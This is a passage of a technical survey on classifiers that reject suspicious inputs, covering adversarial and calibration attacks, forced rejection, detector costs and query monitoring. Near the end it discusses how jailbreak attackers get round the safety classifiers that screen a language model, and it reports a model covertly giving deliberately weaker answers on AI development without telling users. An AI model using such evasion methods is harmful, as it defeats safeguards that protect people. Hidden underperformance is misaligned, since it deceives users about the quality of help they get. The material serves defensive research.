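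This affects whether rejection is worth its cost. In the example with a million inputs, suppose reviewers never make mistakes and half of the false rejections would have received wrong labels. Rejection then prevents about 5,000 ordinary errors and 60 successful attacks, so it is worthwhile if a wrong label costs more than two reviews. Now suppose a detector's false rejections are unrelated to the classifier's errors, and the classifier mislabels 6% of clean inputs. Rejection then prevents about 600 ordinary errors and the same 60 attacks, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong label costs more than 15 reviews.

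There is less evidence on noisy and blurred pictures. CCAT's error of 8.5% on pictures with noise, blur and similar defects counts only the pictures it accepted, and we can't tell from that figure how many it rejected. A system could reach a low error rate in fog by rejecting most foggy pictures. Ma and colleagues trained their detector on harmless noisy pictures, which should help it with that kind of noise, but an engineer would still have to test it on other defects.

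### Uneven rejection across groups

An average false rejection rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied confidence thresholds on five image and text datasets. They define a prediction's margin as its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With two classes, they rescale confidence so that a probability of 50% becomes 0 and one of 88% becomes 1. A threshold of 1 then rejects every prediction with a margin between −1 and 1.

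Suppose the margins of a large group are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A smaller group's margins have the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.5, because the classifier relies on a feature that misleads it for that group.

| | Large group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without rejection | 84.1% | 30.9% |
| Share rejected at a threshold of 1 | 47.7% | 62.5% |
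| Accuracy on accepted inputs | 95.6% | 17.8% |

The system rejects inputs from the smaller group more often, and its labels for the ones it accepts are less accurate. Raising the threshold removes the uncertain predictions, but most of the confident predictions in this group are wrong.

Jones and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier that predicts hair colour from photographs of celebrities. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved but accuracy on the worst group fell. In a task that compares pairs of sentences, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. When the system accepted half of all inputs instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. Training the network to reach similar accuracy on every group before any rejection greatly reduced the problem, but this requires group labels during training, which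 the engineer may not have.

Later work looks at whose inputs are rejected. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) measures what share of each group's inputs a fixed vision-language model answers when the same threshold applies to every group. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), abstaining on low confidence disproportionately affects small subgroups, and tests that compare only broad groups can miss this.

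Jones and colleagues tested only confidence scores, but detectors based on distance could well have a similar problem. If few training pictures show a certain breed of dog, its features may lie far from the average for dogs. Separate thresholds for each label, like those of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, don't prevent this. If one dog picture in ten showed a rare breed, a detector could reject 3% of the pictures of common breeds and 23% of those of rare breeds and still meet its 5% target for the label "dog".

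### Lowering confidence without changing the label

An attacker can also cause false rejections, for example to make a service useless or to overwhelm its reviewers. This usually takes a smaller change than causing a wrong label. The cat photograph from the first section had logits of 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the attacker in the linear example could change the gap between them by 1.2 per step on the colour scale. One step reduces the gap from 3 to 1.8 and the confidence from 90.6% to 79%. A system with an 80% threshold then rejects a picture that it still labels correctly. Changing the label would take more than 2.5 steps.

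*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* describes an attack called ACE. It computes how each pixel affects the model's confidence, then alters the image in one step that lowers the confidence if the predicted label is right and raises it if the label is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, ACE halves the step size and tries again, up to 15 times. Accuracy therefore stays exactly the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy sees nothing unusual. ACE requires the correct labels, or labels from another accurate model. An attacker who only wants to cause rejections doesn't need them and can lower the confidence on every input.

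On EfficientNet, which labels 77.67% of ImageNet pictures correctly, ACE raised the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.069 to 0.553 with changes of at most 1.3 colour steps. The area would be 0.558 if every wrong label had higher confidence than every right one, so the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. The plotted curve is consistent with this, since nearly all of the most confident fifth of the labels are wrong. The paper's introduction gives a much lower error rate of about 20% for the most confident predictions, which doesn't fit the curve.

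Another test used SelectiveNet, a network that learns its own rejection score during training. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, accepted 77.8% of pictures and mislabelled 0.67% of those. Under attack, with the threshold adjusted to accept the same share, it mislabelled 8.29% of the accepted pictures. These errors made up 6.45% of all pictures, and the network's total error rate was 6.46%. It therefore accepted practically every picture it had mislabelled, and it had correctly labelled nearly all the pictures it rejected.

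### Calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four attacks that change confidence but not labels. One lowers confidence, one raises it, one combines the two as ACE does, and one pushes confidence towards random values. To lower confidence in the predicted class k, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that minimises

p_k(x + δ) − max over j ≠ k of p_j(x + δ)

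while k remains the top class. The ideal result is a near tie in which the original label just wins. Their main version needs only the network's output probabilities. It tries random changes to the picture and keeps a change only if the gap shrinks and the label stays the same.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
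| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 74 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 88.2% | 40.4% | 119 |
| ResNet-50, German traffic signs | 97.2% | 98.0% | 59.1% | 198 |
| Vision transformer, German traffic signs | 94.7% | 92.2% | 49.8% | 170 |

Obadinma and colleagues did not report rejection rates, but the average confidence gives a lower limit on them. If a share r of the images fell below a 90% threshold, the average confidence would be at least 0.9 × (1 − r). The average for traffic signs was 59.1%, so a system with that threshold would reject at least 34% of them. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the minimum is 48%.

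Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For traffic signs that started at about 90% confidence, an attacker targeting ResNet-50 needed an average of 12 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 99 queries to raise it to 99%. Softmax partly explains this. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% reduces the gap between the logits by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% increases it by 2.4. Forcing a rejection can therefore take fewer queries than getting a low-confidence error accepted.

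Compression scaling, one of the proposed defences, moves low confidence scores into a higher and narrower range. It greatly reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but it is unlikely to help with rejection because it keeps the scores in the same order. Once the operator resets the threshold to reject the same share of clean inputs, the system makes the same decisions as before.

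Adversarial training changes the network itself and is more promising, though the evidence is mixed. Under the combined attack on traffic signs, ResNet-50's calibration error was about 42% without a defence and 16% after adversarial training. Training specifically on calibration attacks was less effective, leaving an error of 32%. On ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training gave no significant protection against ACE.

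Chen and colleagues measured forced rejection more directly by searching for small input changes that push confidence below the rejection threshold. By their total robust losses, CCAT is far more vulnerable to this attack than an adversarially trained network with a threshold. EV-AT is designed to keep the evidence stable under attack, so in principle it should also resist forced rejection.

### Setting off a detector

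Against a separate detector, the attacker looks for the change that maximises the suspicion score while the label stays the same:

maximise s(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, subject to f(x + δ) = y

In the example with two features, a genuine dog at (5, 5) passes the distance detector. If an attacker moves its features to (5.7, 4.3), the classifier still labels it "dog" with 98.8% confidence, but the squared distance rises to 6.01 and the detector rejects it. This change is about 70% as large as the smallest one that would alter the label. If the attacker continues to (6, 4), the picture has the same features as the altered cat that the detector is supposed to catch, so no threshold on those features can accept one and reject the other.

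Chen and colleagues ran attacks that force rejection on CPR and on a network with an abstain class. For the abstain class, the attack maximised that class's probability. It had no measurable effect on CIFAR-10, where the failure rate stayed at 53.3%, probably because the network had learned to reject very little. For CPR, the attack searched for images whose predicted label would change during CPR's own PGD test, which can happen when an image is moved towards a class boundary without crossing it. On MNIST, CPR's loss was 3.9% when the only rejections counted were those of clean digits. It rose to 29.5% under a ramp loss, where the penalty for rejection falls steadily as the perturbation grows and reaches zero at the full budget. The loss for a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network rose only from 8.4% to 11.7%.

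Adding a detector for calibration attacks doesn't stop attackers from forcing rejections either. Obadinma and colleagues tested the LID and Mahalanobis detectors on CIFAR-100 against attacks that use only the network's outputs. When the attack lowered confidence instead of changing the label, the area under the ROC curve fell from 90.1% to 54.2% for LID and from 99.8% to 90.2% for Mahalanobis. Even a perfect detector would reject the image, which is what the attacker wanted. Detection would still be useful if it helped the operator identify and block the source of the attack.

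### Why robust error rates can miss forced rejection

The robust error rates used by Tramèr and by Stutz and colleagues count rejecting an altered picture as a success, so they don't count forced rejections as errors. Neither does a test based only on labels, such as AutoAttack on its own, because the label hasn't changed.

Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels 950 of 1,000 clean pictures, and no attack can make it accept a wrong label for any of them. An attacker then forces it to reject 900 of the 950. Tramèr's risk is 5% with or without this attack, but users receive only 50 labels. A tester can expose this by also reporting the share of normally accepted pictures that some permitted change causes the system to reject. Chen and colleagues' graded rejection loss combines such failures with wrong labels.

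### What happens after a rejection

Under the classical rule for the reject option, a rejection is worthwhile only if the loss from using the fallback is smaller than the expected loss from accepting the label. A forced rejection usually fails this test because the classifier had the right label, so the operator incurs the fallback loss without preventing an error.

Human review suits decisions that can wait. *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar et al., 2025) describes a system that sends uncertain X-rays to clinicians, because an overlooked disease can delay treatment. Its network estimates the probability of four conditions separately, and one version rejects an image only if all four estimates are uncertain. This reduces the number of reviews, but the operator has to decide separately what to do about conditions that remain uncertain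 in accepted images.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a judge who sentences a defendant without a model's advice because the model abstained. Women and people from racialised communities may face this more often, because they are under-represented in the training data. Whether it harms them depends on how well the judge decides without the model.

Reviewers also have limited time. In the example with a million inputs, an attacker who forced another 10,000 rejections a day would double the queue. If the reviewers then hurried, or the operator accepted the backlog without checking it, real attacks could get through.

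A slower model can take over if it doesn't share the first model's weakness. When Obadinma and colleagues designed confidence-lowering attacks on a vision transformer and used them on a ResNet, the ResNet's average confidence on CIFAR-100 fell from 91.6% to 78.0%, or to 72.9% when the attacks used the transformer's gradients. Both models may therefore reject the same altered image.

Stopping is not always a safe response to a rejected input. If a car can't read a speed-limit sign in one video frame, it can keep its current limit and wait for the next frame. But it may reject an altered sign in every frame, and it then needs another source for the limit, such as a map or the driver. Stopping suddenly on a motorway could cause a collision, while reading a limit of 60 as 50 would probably do little harm, so rejecting the label could be worse than accepting it, even if it were certainly wrong.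 At a junction, misreading a stop sign could be far more dangerous than braking unnecessarily. The same confidence or detector score may therefore justify rejection at the junction but not on the motorway.

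## Installing and running each design

Confidence reduction takes extra computation once, when an engineer retrains the classifier. A separate detector doesn't change the classifier or its labels, but it needs its own training and then uses extra computation on every input.

### Training cost

Training against attacks takes a lot of computation because each attack step needs about as much as an ordinary training step on the same picture. Both require a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. An engineer can therefore estimate the total computation by counting steps. CCAT attacks half of each batch with 40 steps per picture. For a batch of 100, that adds 2,000 attack steps to the usual 100 training steps, so CCAT takes about 21 times as much computation as ordinary training of the same length.

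Vashagh and Razavi-Far used only seven attack steps per picture to train their verifier. Each step runs through both networks, and the verifier then trains on the clean and altered versions, which makes about 16 network passes per picture. They trained the classifier for 50 rounds on 70% of the labelled pictures, then the verifier for 20 rounds on half of the labelled pictures. By this count, training the verifier takes about 4.6 times as much computation as training the classifier.

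The two methods differ in training compute mostly because they use different numbers of attack steps. With seven steps instead of 40, CCAT would need about 4.5 times as much compute as ordinary training, though the weaker attack might make it less robust.

The verifier also needs labelled pictures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used 20% of theirs for the activation signatures, 50% for training the verifier, 15% for choosing its best version and 15% for setting the thresholds. On CIFAR-10, the last 15% is 7,500 pictures, or about 750 per label, so each threshold depends on the 37 or so with the highest scores. With more labels, there would be fewer pictures for each. If fewer than 20 of the pictures for setting thresholds receive a label, the system uses a common threshold for that label. An operator whose classifier has already trained on every available picture would have to collect new ones.

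### Computation on every input

A confidence threshold adds one comparison to the classifier's normal work, while the verifier adds a second forward pass. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured a total of 0.359 milliseconds per picture for both networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.405 on STL-10, whose pictures have nine times as many pixels. They give no time for the classifier alone, but the two networks have the same architecture, so the classifier would probably take about half as long. The verifier uses the classifier's label only after finishing its own pass, so an operator with two processors could run both networks at once and add almost no delay.

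The cost of other rejection rules varies widely. These estimates count a backward pass as two forward passes:

| Rejection rule | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, with or without CCAT | 1 |
| Small detector on the classifier's activations | Slightly more than 1 |
| Verifier as large as the classifier | 2 |
| Comparison with three filtered copies | 4 |
| CPR with ten attack steps | About 31 |
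| Variation over 50 runs with activations switched off | About 50 |

The verifier would need only six minutes of computing time to check a million clean CIFAR-10 pictures. But it rejected 5.55% of clean pictures. At that rate, it would reject 55,500 of the million, and people would need about 460 hours to review them at 30 seconds each.

### Replacing the classifier

Operators replace classifiers when a better or cheaper network becomes available. How much of the defence they then have to rebuild depends on what its score measures:

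| Rejection rule | Work after a replacement |
|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | Set a new threshold |
| Confidence of a CCAT network | Repeat the adversarial training and set a new threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | Recompute the class averages and covariance, refit the layer weights and set a new threshold |
| Network on the classifier's activations | Train a new detector or adapt the old one |
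| Verifier | Set new thresholds, test it against attacks on the new pair of networks and retrain it if it fails |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | None, because the score depends only on the picture |

The verifier takes the picture as input, so it can still run beside a new classifier with the same list of labels. But it was trained on pictures that fooled the old classifier, and the new one may make different mistakes. A detector that takes activations as input has a more basic problem, because separately trained networks arrange their features differently, so its inputs no longer represent the features it was trained on.

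GraphRectify, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far published in October 2026, is meant to save part of such a detector when the classifier is replaced. The detector takes activations from four depths of the classifier, and a small layer at each depth condenses them into 128 numbers. A graph network combines the four sets, giving more weight to connections between similar sets, and a final network computes the probability that the picture is adversarial. When the classifier is replaced, the engineer keeps the graph network and the final network fixed, and trains new condensing layers and a small correction network at each depth. The correction network compares the 128 numbers from the new classifier with those from the old one for the same picture, and adjusts each of the new numbers by at most 0.1.

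Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three replacements. When they reused the old detector without training anything, the average area under the ROC curve was 29.9%, worse than guessing. Training a new detector gave 84.0%, and GraphRectify gave 87.7%. The result depended on how much of the training data they used:

| Share of training pictures | New detector | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.9% | 76.4% |
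| 5% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| 10% | 85.6% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 91.8% |

The new detectors hardly improved when given more than 5% of the data, perhaps because their training was so short. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, each trained for at most 100 batches, or 12,800 images. GraphRectify had the same limit, but its graph network had already trained for up to 200 batches on the old classifier. More training might therefore close part of the new detectors' gap with GraphRectify, but probably not all of it, because on SVHN both methods had up to 600 batches and GraphRectify still led 93.8% to 81.9%.

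GraphRectify also has to keep the old classifier running to supply the comparison numbers. Its largest gain came when MobileNetV2, a network designed to need little computation, replaced a ResNet-18. The area was 85.0%, compared with 78.1% for a new detector. An operator who made that change to save computation would still have to run the ResNet-18 on every input.

### What attackers learn from the answers

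An attacker who can only submit pictures learns from whatever the system returns. If it returns all the class probabilities, the attacker can change a few pixels, see whether the probability of "dog" rises, and so estimate the gradient. If it returns only a label, most small changes don't alter the output. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, report that two common black-box attacks need roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries against an undefended classifier. They note that an operator can weaken attacks that rely on probabilities by rounding the probabilities or adding noise to them.

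Under confidence reduction, the classifier's confidence also determines whether a picture is rejected, so returning it shows an attacker how close the picture is to being accepted. With a separate detector, the operator can return the classifier's confidence to users who need it and keep the detector's score private.

Rejections reveal information to an attacker even if the system returns no scores. If an attacker blends a photograph of a dog into one of a cat, the answers change from "dog" to "reject" and then to "cat". The rejections hide the boundary between the two classes, but the attacker can now locate the boundary between accepted and rejected dogs, which is the one needed to attack a system that rejects inputs. If a reviewer labels each rejected picture and the system returns that label, the attacker can detect a rejection only by the delay.

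### Extra protection for low-confidence inputs

Attacks that see only labels usually have to work close to a boundary between classes. At the boundary, the two leading classes are equally probable, so neither can exceed 50%. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) therefore apply a defence only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. The system then adds noise to the picture, crops it at random or compresses it before classifying it. Otherwise it returns the label as usual. The changes make the answers near the boundary less reliable for the attacker, and no input goes to a reviewer.

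The test of added noise used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy and a strong attack that accounts for randomness in the classifier's answers. The attack was allowed 20,000 queries per image and an L2 perturbation budget of 3.

| Inputs that receive noise | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 50% | 95% | 44% |
| Confidence below 80% | 94% | 59% |
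| Confidence below 97% | 87% | 64% |
| All | 82% | 71% |

A threshold of 80% keeps most of the protection and nearly all of the clean accuracy. But each figure for accuracy under attack comes from only 100 pictures, and some results vary erratically. In a test with image compression on CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 79%, 47%, 90% and 51% at thresholds of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The choice of pictures is unlikely to explain swings that large, so the attack probably performed unevenly.

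The method needs no retraining, but adversarial training gave better protection against the stronger of the two attacks tested. At a clean accuracy of about 91%, an adversarially trained network had 83% accuracy under that attack, compared with 43% for the method with random cropping. The method did better against the other attack, with 84% accuracy compared with 76%.

It also gives no protection against an adversarial picture that the model classifies with high confidence. Zimmer and colleagues add that attackers who can see the confidence scores can more easily avoid low-confidence regions, which is another reason to withhold the scores.

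### Watching the sequence of queries

Some detectors keep a record of earlier queries, because a score for one picture can't show that it is the 5,000th slightly different copy of the same photograph. Blacklight, for example, flags a query that closely resembles previous ones, so it could also flag harmless frames from a fixed security camera, which resemble each other.

Lee, Fang and Chang added a second test to distinguish attacks from ordinary camera frames. Their system first rounds the pixel values coarsely, using a secret random offset, and compares samples of the picture with samples from earlier queries. After collecting at least 15 similar pictures, it checks how the classifier's probability for the first picture's label changes over the sequence. This probability tends to drift during an attack, because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, but it should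 vary without a trend across ordinary camera frames. The system uses a standard statistical test for correlation over time to decide whether to raise an alarm. The operator stores the probabilities internally, so this works even if users see only labels.

Averaged over five attacks, the results were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries flagged | CIFAR-10: harmless queries flagged | ImageNet: attack queries flagged | ImageNet: harmless queries flagged |
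|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity and trend | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The system detected attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, long before they could normally succeed. Lee, Fang and Chang shuffled the camera frames in this experiment, which would remove any natural trend. They also tested 100 sequences of successive frames on each dataset, and the system flagged none of them. A scene that changes steadily, such as a street at dusk, might still cause a false alarm.

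Another experiment used two attacks designed to evade similarity checks, each on 20 pictures per dataset. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. With only 20 pictures, the true success rate of an attack could be as high as 14%. The experiment tested only the similarity check, so it doesn't show how well the trend test would resist an attacker who knew about it.

Monitoring needs little hardware. The stored samples took up about 7.5 megabytes, and the stored probabilities took up at most 17.9 megabytes. Processing 30,000 queries on an ordinary processor took about one minute for CIFAR-10 (2 milliseconds per query) and 2.5 minutes for ImageNet. But a monitor can't detect an attack prepared on a private copy of the model and submitted once. To catch such an attack, the operator still needs a confidence score or detector that works on a single input.

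### Classifiers that screen a language model

The AI company Anthropic has published figures on the drawbacks of using separate detectors at large scale. Its classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model give harmful help that it would normally refuse, and concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first version of these classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported 23.7% more computation and a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, measured on 5,000 conversations with the company's model, Claude.

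*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less compute. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the language model already computes. If the probe's score is high, a separate language model reads the request and the answer together, and the system combines its score with the probe's. In a one-month shadow deployment, where the system ran on real traffic without affecting the answers, the probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

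The saving comes from how rarely the expensive classifier runs:

cost per request = cost of stage 1 + share passed on × cost of stage 2

In an earlier two-stage version, the first stage used a third as much computation as the second and passed on 10% of requests, so the average request took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computation of one second-stage run. The probe uses almost no computation, so the new system's figure is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the new system's total as about 1% of the language model's own computation.

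| System | Computation compared with the earlier generation | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in computation is large, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the original 0.38%, a fall of 87%. In this table, which compares all the systems on similar terms, the earlier generation's refusal rate is only 0.073%, and the final system refuses more often than two of the alternatives. The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weak. If it were as vulnerable as the version without a probe, there would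 still have been a nearly 50% chance that testers found at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

An image classifier could use the same two-stage arrangement, running the verifier only on suspicious pictures, but the first stage would have to resist attacks too. An ordinary classifier's confidence would be a poor first stage, since confident errors would never reach the verifier. The probe has to change when the language model does, because it reads that model's activations, whereas the second classifier reads text and could work with a new model.

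As with adversarial pictures, a jailbreak attacker has to get past the detector and still obtain the unwanted output, and can adapt to the detector's decisions. But a jailbreak attacker can rewrite the whole request, so no norm or perturbation budget limits the change. There is also no unaltered original with a known correct label, and the detector looks for harmful content instead of signs of alteration. Tramèr's theorems rely on distances between inputs, so they don't apply directly. Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one kind of disguise and to 49% with another. That loss limits attackers somewhat as a perturbation budget does, but nobody sets it in advance.

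Anthropic's later products have handled rejected requests in two ways. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, accepting many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. When asked about developing advanced AI, the model gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that this caused a backlash among researchers and developers. Anthropic then made these interventions visible, although its developer account, quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, acknowledged that visible safeguards can be probed. Hiding rejections keeps information from attackers, but it also keeps legitimate users from knowing that they received a worse answer.

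### Matching the design to the system

An operator can also use both designs, so that an adversarial picture has to be classified with high confidence and also pass a detector. The combination rejects more clean pictures: if each rule independently rejects 5% of them, together they reject 9.75%. To stay at 5% overall, the operator would have to set each rule to reject about 2.5%, and each would then miss more attacks.

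| Condition | Suitable design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can't retrain the classifier or must keep its labels | Separate detector | The classifier stays unchanged |
| The device has little memory or computing power | Confidence reduction | It needs only one network and one forward pass |
| The operator replaces the classifier often | Detector that reads the picture itself | Part or all of it can stay in use |
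| Few labelled pictures are available for each class | Confidence reduction with one threshold | Separate thresholds would depend on very few pictures |
| Users need to see confidence scores | Separate detector with a private score | The published confidence doesn't reveal the rejection score |
| Attackers can only submit queries | Either design, with query monitoring and no published rejection score | The search leaves a pattern across many inputs |
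| Attackers may have a copy of the model | Either design, trained against attacks on its own rejection rule | The operator may see only the final picture |
| A wrong label is very costly and reviewers have time | Both designs | An attack has to pass two tests, at the price of more false rejections or looser thresholds |
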